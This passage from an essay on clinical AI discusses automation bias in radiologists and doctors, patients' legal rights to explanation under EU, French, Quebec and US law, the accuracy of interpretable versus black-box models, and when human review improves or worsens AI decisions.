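Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how much AI suggestions sway radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only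 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

All the radiologists had the image in front of them and were free to disagree, so they would pass the second part of the test. Many of their ratings still seem to have followed the suggestion. No patient's care depended on the answers, so radiologists may be more careful at work, but they may also be busier.

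A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, comes even closer to the first question, because the researchers changed only the output. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan the same six written cases and let them consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output, so training alone may not solve the problem. The trial was small and used invented cases, and the doctors given the flawed advice still got most of the marks.

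Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to review well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI was responsible, doctors with the time and authority to disagree with a system could still become less able to judge when they should.

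Reviewers may agree with 99 per cent of a system's outputs because the system is excellent or because they have stopped checking, so the rate of agreement doesn't show whether they are judging for themselves. A hospital could learn more by asking clinicians to record their own view before they see the output. It could also test clinicians on old cases with deliberately wrong outputs, much as Dratsch and colleagues did.

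### Wrong referrals and refused treatment

The argument covers only consequential decisions, and a wrong referral usually has smaller consequences than a refusal of treatment. The 65 people IDx-DR wrongly flagged would face some worry, a trip and perhaps a fee before a specialist could correct the mistake. If the lung cancer system is wrong, nobody is due to look at the patient again, and the tumour may spread before anyone does. Unnecessary referrals can still do harm where specialists are scarce, because each one makes somebody else wait.

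The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is more reluctant to test a use of AI when a mistake could do serious or lasting harm. This is a sensible way to decide which decisions are consequential, but it also matters whether the patient would notice the mistake. A patient whose insurer stops paying for her nursing home knows there is a decision to fight, but one whom a screening system wrongly clears is relieved and doesn't know that she has lost a chance of treatment.

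She can have another test next year, and her eyes may not get much worse before then. But many people with diabetes miss their examinations, and a clear result gives them little reason to return promptly. If she later loses some of her sight and asks why nobody sent her to a specialist, the clinic may only be able to tell her that the system is right about most people.

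## What does the law give patients?

A patient may have a moral right to an explanation but be unable to enforce it in court. Legal rights to explanation exist mainly in Europe and Quebec, and most were written with lenders and government offices in mind rather than hospitals. In the United States, patients have stronger claims against insurers than against the doctors and hospitals that treat them.

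### From French law to the GDPR

In *The Right to Explanation in AI*, Zawati (2025) traces the legal right to explanation to France's data protection law of 1978, which let people learn and challenge the reasoning behind automated processing used against them. The law also prohibited companies and public bodies from judging someone's behaviour solely on an automated profile, and prohibited courts from basing such judgements on a profile even in part.

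The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 spread a similar rule across Europe. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on an automated evaluation of, for example, their work, creditworthiness or conduct, and a right to know the logic involved. The directive's examples did not include health, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it in 2018, includes health in its definition of profiling.

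The stated reasons for these laws rarely mention dignity. The French law comes close when it opens by declaring that computing must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. When the European Commission proposed the directive in 1990, it wanted people to have a part in important decisions about them, and worried that institutions would judge them by their "data shadow". This concern resembles Waldron's idea that people of equal rank are entitled to a hearing. In 1992 the Commission added that a computer's result can look so objective that officials give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility, which is a concern about automation bias.

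The GDPR mentions human dignity in an article about employment. Recital 71, the part of the preamble that explains the rule on automated decisions, refers instead to errors, discrimination and fair processing. A lawyer could still interpret the rule as protecting dignity by citing the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose first article makes dignity inviolable, but the lawmakers did not give that as their reason.

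### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on her or affects her to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent. To base such a decision on health data, a hospital needs suitable safeguards and either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Hospitals usually process patients' records under a separate provision for medical care, but that provision does not permit fully automated decisions.

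If the lung cancer patient lived in the EU, she would have a good case. She never consented to a computer making the decision, and losing an operation that might save her life is surely a significant effect. The hospital might answer that the system only produced a score and that the surgeon decided.

The German credit agency SCHUFA tried a similar defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) that is usually called SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but claimed the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also pointed out that its clients made the actual decisions.

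The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew strongly on it and refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Otherwise, the woman would have had no one to ask for an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would not have owed her an explanation. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

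The ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and a patient would need similar evidence about surgeons. If surgeons refuse to operate on nearly everyone who scores above 0.8, the company that supplies the scores may be making the decisions, even if someone else signs the letters. The ruling is much less useful to her if surgeons often disagree with the score.

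SCHUFA therefore mainly addresses whether the output settles the decision, while guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities address whether a human could have decided otherwise. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A surgeon who isn't allowed to assess the case clearly doesn't qualify, and one who has two minutes and sees only the score probably doesn't either.

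### What the hospital would have to explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people who are subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to explanation, a dispute that *The black box and the physician* (Desmoulin, 2024) describes. Supporters of the right cited Recital 71, which includes "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Sandra Wachter and colleagues replied in 2017 that recitals are not binding, and that the binding articles require only general information about how a system works. Article 22 lists human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a chance to contest the decision, but not an explanation.

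In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU largely settled whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the credit agency said it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the process worked and of its result. Without one, they could not properly express their view of the decision or contest it.

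The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in a concise form that the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company cannot refuse to explain because its system is complicated. If it claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

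The lung cancer patient's hospital could follow the court's suggestion by rerunning the network with a better breathing test result and telling her how much her score falls. She could then ask for another breathing test, but the hospital would have explained her score without justifying it.

Rerunning the network also might not reveal the principles "actually applied". If it doesn't, and complexity is no excuse, a hospital that cannot explain its system would seem to break the law by using it to make decisions. The court did not draw that conclusion, but Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, proposes that lawmakers allow fully automated decisions only when the model is interpretable. This is very close to the conclusion of the five-step argument, although Douglas bases it on fairness and public scrutiny rather than dignity.

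### How adding a reviewer can remove the claim

Article 22 applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and in medicine a clinician usually has the final say. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that human oversight, which is supposed to protect patients, may weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

Suppose a hospital responds to a patient's complaint by letting surgeons overrule the system. If the surgeons now examine each patient and form their own view, she loses little if Article 22 no longer applies, because her surgeon can give her his reasons. If they sign whatever the system recommends, she can argue that their involvement is token and that Article 22 still applies. However, she would have to prove this, and the hospital holds the records she would need.

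Many cases fall between these two. A surgeon may study the file carefully, find the case close and rely on the 0.82 to decide. Or the score may sway him without his noticing, as happened to radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. The decision is then not solely automated, so the patient loses her right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn how the system produced the score, even though a different score might have got her the operation. She can still ask for the score itself, because it is personal data about her.

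French law partly avoids the paradox. Under Article L. 4001-3 of the Public Health Code, which dates from 2021, a clinician who uses a medical device based on machine learning must make sure that the patient knows about it and learns what the result means, even when the clinician makes the decision. The article also requires designers to make the device's operation explainable to its users, meaning doctors rather than patients. But Desmoulin calls the wording evasive and reported in 2024 that the government had not yet issued the order needed to put it into effect.

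### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to solving the problem. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text, which lets a person demand an explanation of a decision that an organisation has taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The word "solely" does not appear, so the decision may have been made by a human. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

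But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III to the Act, and that list includes few medical ones. The main entries are:

- systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare;
- systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance;
- systems that prioritise emergency calls or sort emergency patients by urgency.

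Ordinary diagnostic devices usually count as high-risk under a different rule. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment before sale. These laws include the EU's rules on medical devices. Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), most devices above the lowest risk class fall into this category, but those that hospitals build for their own use do not. Article 86 does not cover devices that are high-risk only because of Annex I. If an AI system misreads a patient's X-ray, the patient therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86 unless the system also falls under Annex III, for example because it triages emergency patients.

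Ankolekar overlooks this limit when suggesting that the Act gives patients a legal basis for questioning AI-driven medical recommendations in general. The lung cancer patient's position is uncertain. In a public hospital, she could argue that the system had decided whether she was eligible for a healthcare service. The hospital would probably reply that it had made a clinical judgement about her treatment. A private hospital would have an easier defence, unless it was acting for a public authority.

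The Act gives hospitals more than it gives patients. Makers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This duty may be limited for medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new provision that allows the Commission to limit such duties where product safety laws already give equivalent protection.

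The same amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed the high-risk rules. The obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into regulated products, which include medical devices, according to National Law Review.

It is less clear when patients can rely on Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the obligations on makers and users. December 2027 is the safer date, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* describes the whole legal framework for them as postponed. Someone might still argue that Article 86 has applied since August 2026. Even in December 2027, the Act will generally exempt systems that were already on the market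 unless their makers change them significantly, although those intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first. A patient refused treatment by a fully automated decision would rely on the GDPR, while one whose doctor had relied partly on an Annex III system would use Article 86. The second patient would learn the system's role in the decision, but perhaps not why it gave her a particular score.

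Unlike Article 22, the AI Act connects some of its rules to dignity. Its preamble lists dignity among the rights at stake when authorities use AI to decide on essential benefits and services, including healthcare. The passage about Article 86 does not mention dignity, and the reason it gives for explanations is that people need them to exercise their rights.

### Quebec's Law 5

In Quebec, Law 5 governs the health information held by hospitals and other health bodies. If such a body makes a decision based exclusively on automated processing, it must tell the patient. If she asks, it must also tell her what information it used, the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters that led to it. She may have the information corrected and put her case to a staff member who can review the decision.

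Quebec's "the reasons and main factors" is closer to what the lung cancer patient wants than the GDPR's "logic involved". According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA*, Quebec also left out the GDPR's exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. But Quebec didn't adopt the GDPR's prohibition either, so its law is less strict than the missing exceptions suggest. A hospital may let a system decide as long as it tells the patient and can answer her questions. The word "exclusively" in the law also raises the paradox of the human reviewer again.

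Zawati argues that a right like this will be either a performance to calm the public or a burden on doctors that holds back healthcare, with no middle ground. Part of the argument is that some systems imitate the brain's neural networks, which scientists don't fully understand. But artificial networks resemble brains only loosely, and engineers can test them in ways that nobody can test a brain. A middle ground also seems possible, since a hospital that uses a readable scorecard could easily name the main factors. Zawati is more convincing in complaining that the law is vague about what counts as a good explanation, which no court had yet clarified.

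In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Lang (2022) reviewed the GDPR and an earlier Quebec bill and concluded that rights to explanation would probably make things worse, because the explanations do not really explain and human oversight is not effective. Lang also shows that patients can't simply rely on malpractice law instead, because to win compensation they usually have to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused their injury. Both are difficult to prove when nobody can tell what the system did.

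### American insurers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A reviewer who signed refusals in batches without opening the files would be unlikely to meet this standard.

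The software must also consider the patient's own records and may not base its conclusion solely on data about a group. This partly answers the complaint that automated systems judge people using other people's data. The law does not address opacity. It allows a black box to help review claims, and it prohibits even a simple list that anyone can read from refusing a claim by itself. The law also does not stop software from approving care, which seems sensible because patients rarely need protection from care their doctors requested.

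Medicare has similar rules for the private Medicare Advantage plans that cover many older Americans. Since 2024 these plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case. Medicare officials said in 2024 guidance that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long someone will need nursing care, but may not end that care because of the prediction alone. Families accuse UnitedHealth of using nH Predict to end care in this way.

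Under both sets of rules, an insurer that refuses care must give the patient its reasons in writing, whether or not it used a computer. These reasons are justifications rather than explanations in the sense used here. The insurer must tell her why the care doesn't meet its criteria, but not what the software predicted or how far the prediction influenced the reviewer. She can still do more with them than with many explanations, because she can appeal to someone outside the company with the power to overturn the decision.

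### The FDA's test

One standard in American law closely resembles the concern about black boxes. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain other medical signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

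The FDA issued new guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the statute's conditions still apply. The lung cancer system would fail at least two of them, because it analyses a scan and doesn't let the surgeon review the basis for its output.

If a system fails the FDA's test, the agency regulates it as a device and may require evidence that it is safe and effective before sale, but failing doesn't bar hospitals from using it. IDx-DR passed through this process even though no clinician interprets its images. Under this test, opacity is therefore a reason for the FDA to scrutinize a system more closely, rather than a wrong to the patient. She receives no explanation and can't sue the manufacturer merely for breaking the statute.

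### Who can demand what

Each entry in the table holds only if the law applies to the body concerned. California's law, for instance, doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage plans or to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can demand, and from whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Someone whom a solely automated decision significantly affects | From the organisation that made the decision: how it used her data to reach the result | Human review and a chance to contest the decision; a complaint to the data protection authority; a court claim, including for compensation |
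| EU AI Act, Article 86 (probably from December 2027) | Someone harmed by a decision based on an Annex III system, even if a human made it | From the organisation using the system: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A complaint to the authority that supervises AI systems, but no right to a new decision |
| French Public Health Code, Article L. 4001-3 | A patient whose clinician uses a device based on machine learning | From the clinician: notice that the device was used and what its result means | None in the article itself |
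| Quebec's Law 5 | A patient subject to an exclusively automated decision | From the health body: the information used, the reasons and the main factors | Correction of the information; a hearing from someone who can review the decision; a complaint to the privacy regulator |
| California's SB 1120 and related insurance law | A member of a state-regulated health plan | From the insurer: a decision by a qualified professional, and the clinical reasons for any refusal | An appeal to the insurer, then an independent medical review that binds it |
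| Medicare Advantage rules | A member whose plan refuses or ends care | From the plan: review by a qualified professional and specific written reasons | An appeal to the plan, then independent review; a fast appeal when nursing care is about to end |
| FDA device law | The FDA, not the patient | From the manufacturer: evidence that a regulated device is safe and effective | The FDA can refuse authorisation or act against an unlawful device; the patient can only report a problem |

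## How much accuracy is at stake?

A hospital that accepts the five-step argument can still switch to an interpretable model, or use the black box only for advice and have a clinician judge each case. How many extra mistakes this would cause depends on how accurate the black box is on its own compared with each alternative. News reports usually compare AI with unaided doctors instead, which would be the right comparison only if the hospital had to choose between relying solely on the black box and using no AI at all.

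### Black boxes and interpretable models

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86. This means that, given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, scored 0.77.

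A set of readable rules learned from the same records surprisingly linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A system that used this pattern to send such patients home could have killed them. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern but couldn't check, so they decided not to use it on patients.

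Caruana and colleagues retold this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and showed that the researchers might not have had to sacrifice accuracy. Their own model adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, and a few more for pairs of facts:

risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

A doctor can plot the asthma term, see that its effect is in the wrong direction, and correct it. On pneumonia records, the model's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest, a black-box method that combines hundreds of decision trees.

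Cynthia Rudin went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) and denied any general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She argued partly that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that a hospital will find one. The search can also be slow. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tables of real-world data and found that those designed to keep models as sparse as possible took much longer to train. They also noted that systematic evaluations of interpretable methods are still scarce.

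Recent results for tables of data mostly support Rudin, but how strongly depends on what counts as interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes with three models that it classes as interpretable, using seven general benchmarks and a score from 0 to 1. On six, the best interpretable model beat the best black box or came within 0.02 of it, and on the seventh it was 0.06 behind. But the best interpretable model was usually XNNTab itself, a neural network designed so that people can describe its internal features. Simpler models sometimes did far worse. On one benchmark, a decision tree scored 0.45, compared with 0.63 for XNNTab and 0.64 for the best black box.

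A method from Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, raises a similar question. They changed the last step of a large, opaque model so that every prediction is a weighted average of known past outcomes:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + …

Each y would be 1 if a past patient died after surgery and 0 if she survived, and each w is how much that patient counts toward the score. On 55 datasets, the modified model did about as well as the opaque ones. The woman with lung cancer could learn which past patients her score came from, and her surgeon could check whether they resembled her. But the earlier layers of the network still set the weights, so he might not be able to tell her why the system rated those patients as similar to her.

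Images are harder for interpretable models because a single point in a scan means nothing by itself. Mirai is a neural network that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer. Donnelly and colleagues built a simpler version, AsymMirai (2024), that relies on differences between the left and right breasts. It still uses a neural network to detect those differences, but it can show where it found them. In tests on more than 200,000 mammograms, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within a year and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with Mirai's 0.84 and 0.71. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that the accuracy gap may generally be wider where a model has to find subtle patterns in very detailed data, though it still has to be measured for each task.

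The lung cancer system uses both kinds of data. Her hospital could probably replace the part that handles her breathing tests and medical history with a readable model, with little loss of accuracy. The scan is harder, but a network could measure the tumour and mark its edges, a radiologist could check the markings, and a scorecard could use the measurements. This would discard anything else the network had detected in the scan, which might be nothing or the reason it was so accurate.

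### AI and clinicians

Claims that AI outperforms doctors came before there was good evidence for them. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) observed in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that most early comparisons had serious methodological flaws, and that researchers had confirmed few of the promising results in clinical practice.

The evidence on AI in breast screening is now much better. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

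Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some would never have caused harm. The final results, published in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore focused on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse, and it narrowly passed that test. They did not show that it prevented interval cancers, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

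Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both. The higher sensitivity is encouraging but partly reflects how researchers calculate it. They divide the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, 93, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78 per cent. Most of the rise therefore came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. The trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die when AI is used.

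MASAI measured an outcome that matters to patients, but it didn't test AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The results support using AI to help radiologists and to decide which mammograms need a second reader. They don't show how many cancers the system would have missed if no radiologist had checked its results.

Most of the evidence on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, comes from tests. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of these models published between January 2022 and September 2025. But Sautmann and Schwartz (2026) explain in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* that the claim that these models diagnose about as well as general physicians rests mainly on written tests and simulated patients. Fewer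 studies have used real patients' information or realistic clinical settings.

Google's AMIE, introduced in January 2024, beat primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures of a diagnostic conversation. *Beyond autonomy* points out that the conversations took place entirely in text, with no real patients and no time limit. Doctors normally see patients in person, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

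In a later evaluation that came closer to practice, Brodeur and colleagues gave an OpenAI model and two experienced doctors the real records of fewer than 100 patients from a Boston emergency department. Other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. The model did better than both doctors, especially with the information available when the patient first arrived. But the model and the doctors all worked from notes that hospital staff had already taken, and their answers didn't affect anyone's treatment.

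Studies of newer models still rely on simulations. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares eight physicians with a clinical AI system and four leading models on 150 invented consultations in Polish. It calls for studies of patient outcomes in working clinics.

One of the first trials to measure this took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of training provide much of the care. An earlier study of the clinics' AI tool had promising results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all, and OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reported that clinicians who used it made fewer errors. The study's researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, except for one from the county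 government.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result instead favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The adjustment matters because patients were spread very unevenly, with one clinic contributing 329 to the AI group and 24 to the other. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have prevented many failures or none.

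The tool clearly improved the clinicians' records. An expert panel judged that those who used it were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The trial would have looked like a success if the records had been the only evidence. It may have been too small to detect a benefit to patients' health, because most patients recover from the infections that bring them to such clinics. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. But a better diagnosis on paper does not show that anyone's health improved, and anyone who says that opaque systems save lives needs evidence that they improve health.

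### Does a clinician improve the AI's decisions?

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A hospital adds a clinician, who reviews every case and overrides the system in 150 of them. She corrects 40 of its errors, but in the other 110 cases the system was right and she makes the decision worse. The number of errors rises to 170:

100 − 40 + 110 = 170

She might still be a good doctor. Working alone, she might have made 200 errors in the same 1,000 cases, in which case the system has helped her even though she has made its decisions worse.

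To reduce the number of errors, she has to correct more outputs than she spoils. If she still overrides 150, at least 76 of them must be wrong. She could also override less often, stepping in only when she is very sure. She might then correct 30 errors and spoil 10 right answers, which would leave 80 errors.

The better the system, the harder this becomes. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. Review reduces errors only if

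e × c > (1 − e) × s

With an error rate of 10 per cent, there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, so the clinician reduces the number of errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. In the example she overrides 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and about 12 per cent of the right ones, which is only about three times as likely. She would help if the system made 300 errors, because she would correct 120 of them and spoil about 86 right answers, leaving 266 errors.

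Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found a similar pattern in 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could combine results from different tasks. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI alone was better, and adding AI improved performance by 0.46 when the person alone was better.

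Two tasks from one of those experiments illustrate the difference. On both, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time on their own and 90 per cent with the AI's help. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still less than the AI managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

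The experiments in that review dated from 2020 to 2023, before most research on today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the work. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies didn't test the AI alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Still, errors by the agents would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier result by chance.

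A study of doctors provides real numbers to compare with the invented ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer written questions. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer and its sources, and decided whether to change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

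That is good news for anyone comparing doctors who use AI with doctors who don't. The published counts also make it possible to work out how the AI would have done alone, and it would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| AI wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

If the doctors are treated as reviewers of the AI, they corrected 31 errors but changed 67 right answers to wrong ones, so errors rose from 92 to 128. They were about three times as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one, much like the clinician in the invented example, but they would have had to be seven times as likely to keep errors from rising. The comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, because the questions came from public collections that it could have seen in training, and the doctors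 had no patient to examine.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. In a randomised study, 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Those with access to AI wrote better plans, but their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. They often left out the AI's good suggestions. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own or the AI's, so the doctors must have known things that the AI missed.

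This result needs some caution, because a computer graded the plans against long lists of appropriate actions, including counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may leave out of a written plan because they seem obvious. The AI systems weren't safe by themselves either. Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. Most of the severe errors were omissions.

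The Kenyan trial also recorded how clinicians responded to the tool's advice in 1,000 cases where it had raised its most serious alert. The expert panel rated 918 of the tool's responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' choice about how far to follow it was clinically justified in only 284 cases. Clinicians may have had reasons that didn't appear in the notes, such as what a patient could afford, but these probably don't explain most of the other 716.

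Accuracy probably depends in part on how doctors and AI work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians and an AI system assess cases separately, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. According to a published summary of the trial, clinicians scored 85 per cent if they saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and 82 per cent if they saw it afterwards, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources. This shows that the arrangement helped the clinicians, but not that they did better than the AI alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of this kind and found, from evidence they called preliminary and highly uncertain, that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

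A hospital could help its clinicians improve on the system's accuracy by giving them information the system lacks. The lung cancer surgeon might learn that the patient had a chest infection on the day of her breathing test, which would give him a good reason to override the 0.82. He would have no such reason in most other cases. Hospitals can also divide the work between clinicians and AI, as in MASAI, where the AI decided which mammograms needed two readers. *AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments may explain the result.

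The kind of error also matters. If the 40 errors that the clinician corrected were missed cancers, and the 110 that she introduced were unnecessary follow-up scans, many patients would be glad she was involved. If she had instead refused 110 people operations they needed, she would have done serious harm. Her overall accuracy would be the same in both cases, so a trial that reported only that figure wouldn't show the difference.

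### What an average can hide

A system can be more accurate overall and still be worse for some patients. Suppose it errs in 5 per cent of cases among 900 patients from one group and 25 per cent among 100 patients from another. It makes 45 + 25 = 70 errors. A clinician who errs in 10 per cent of cases in both groups makes 100. Patients in the smaller group would still be much better off with the clinician, who would make 10 errors among them instead of 25.

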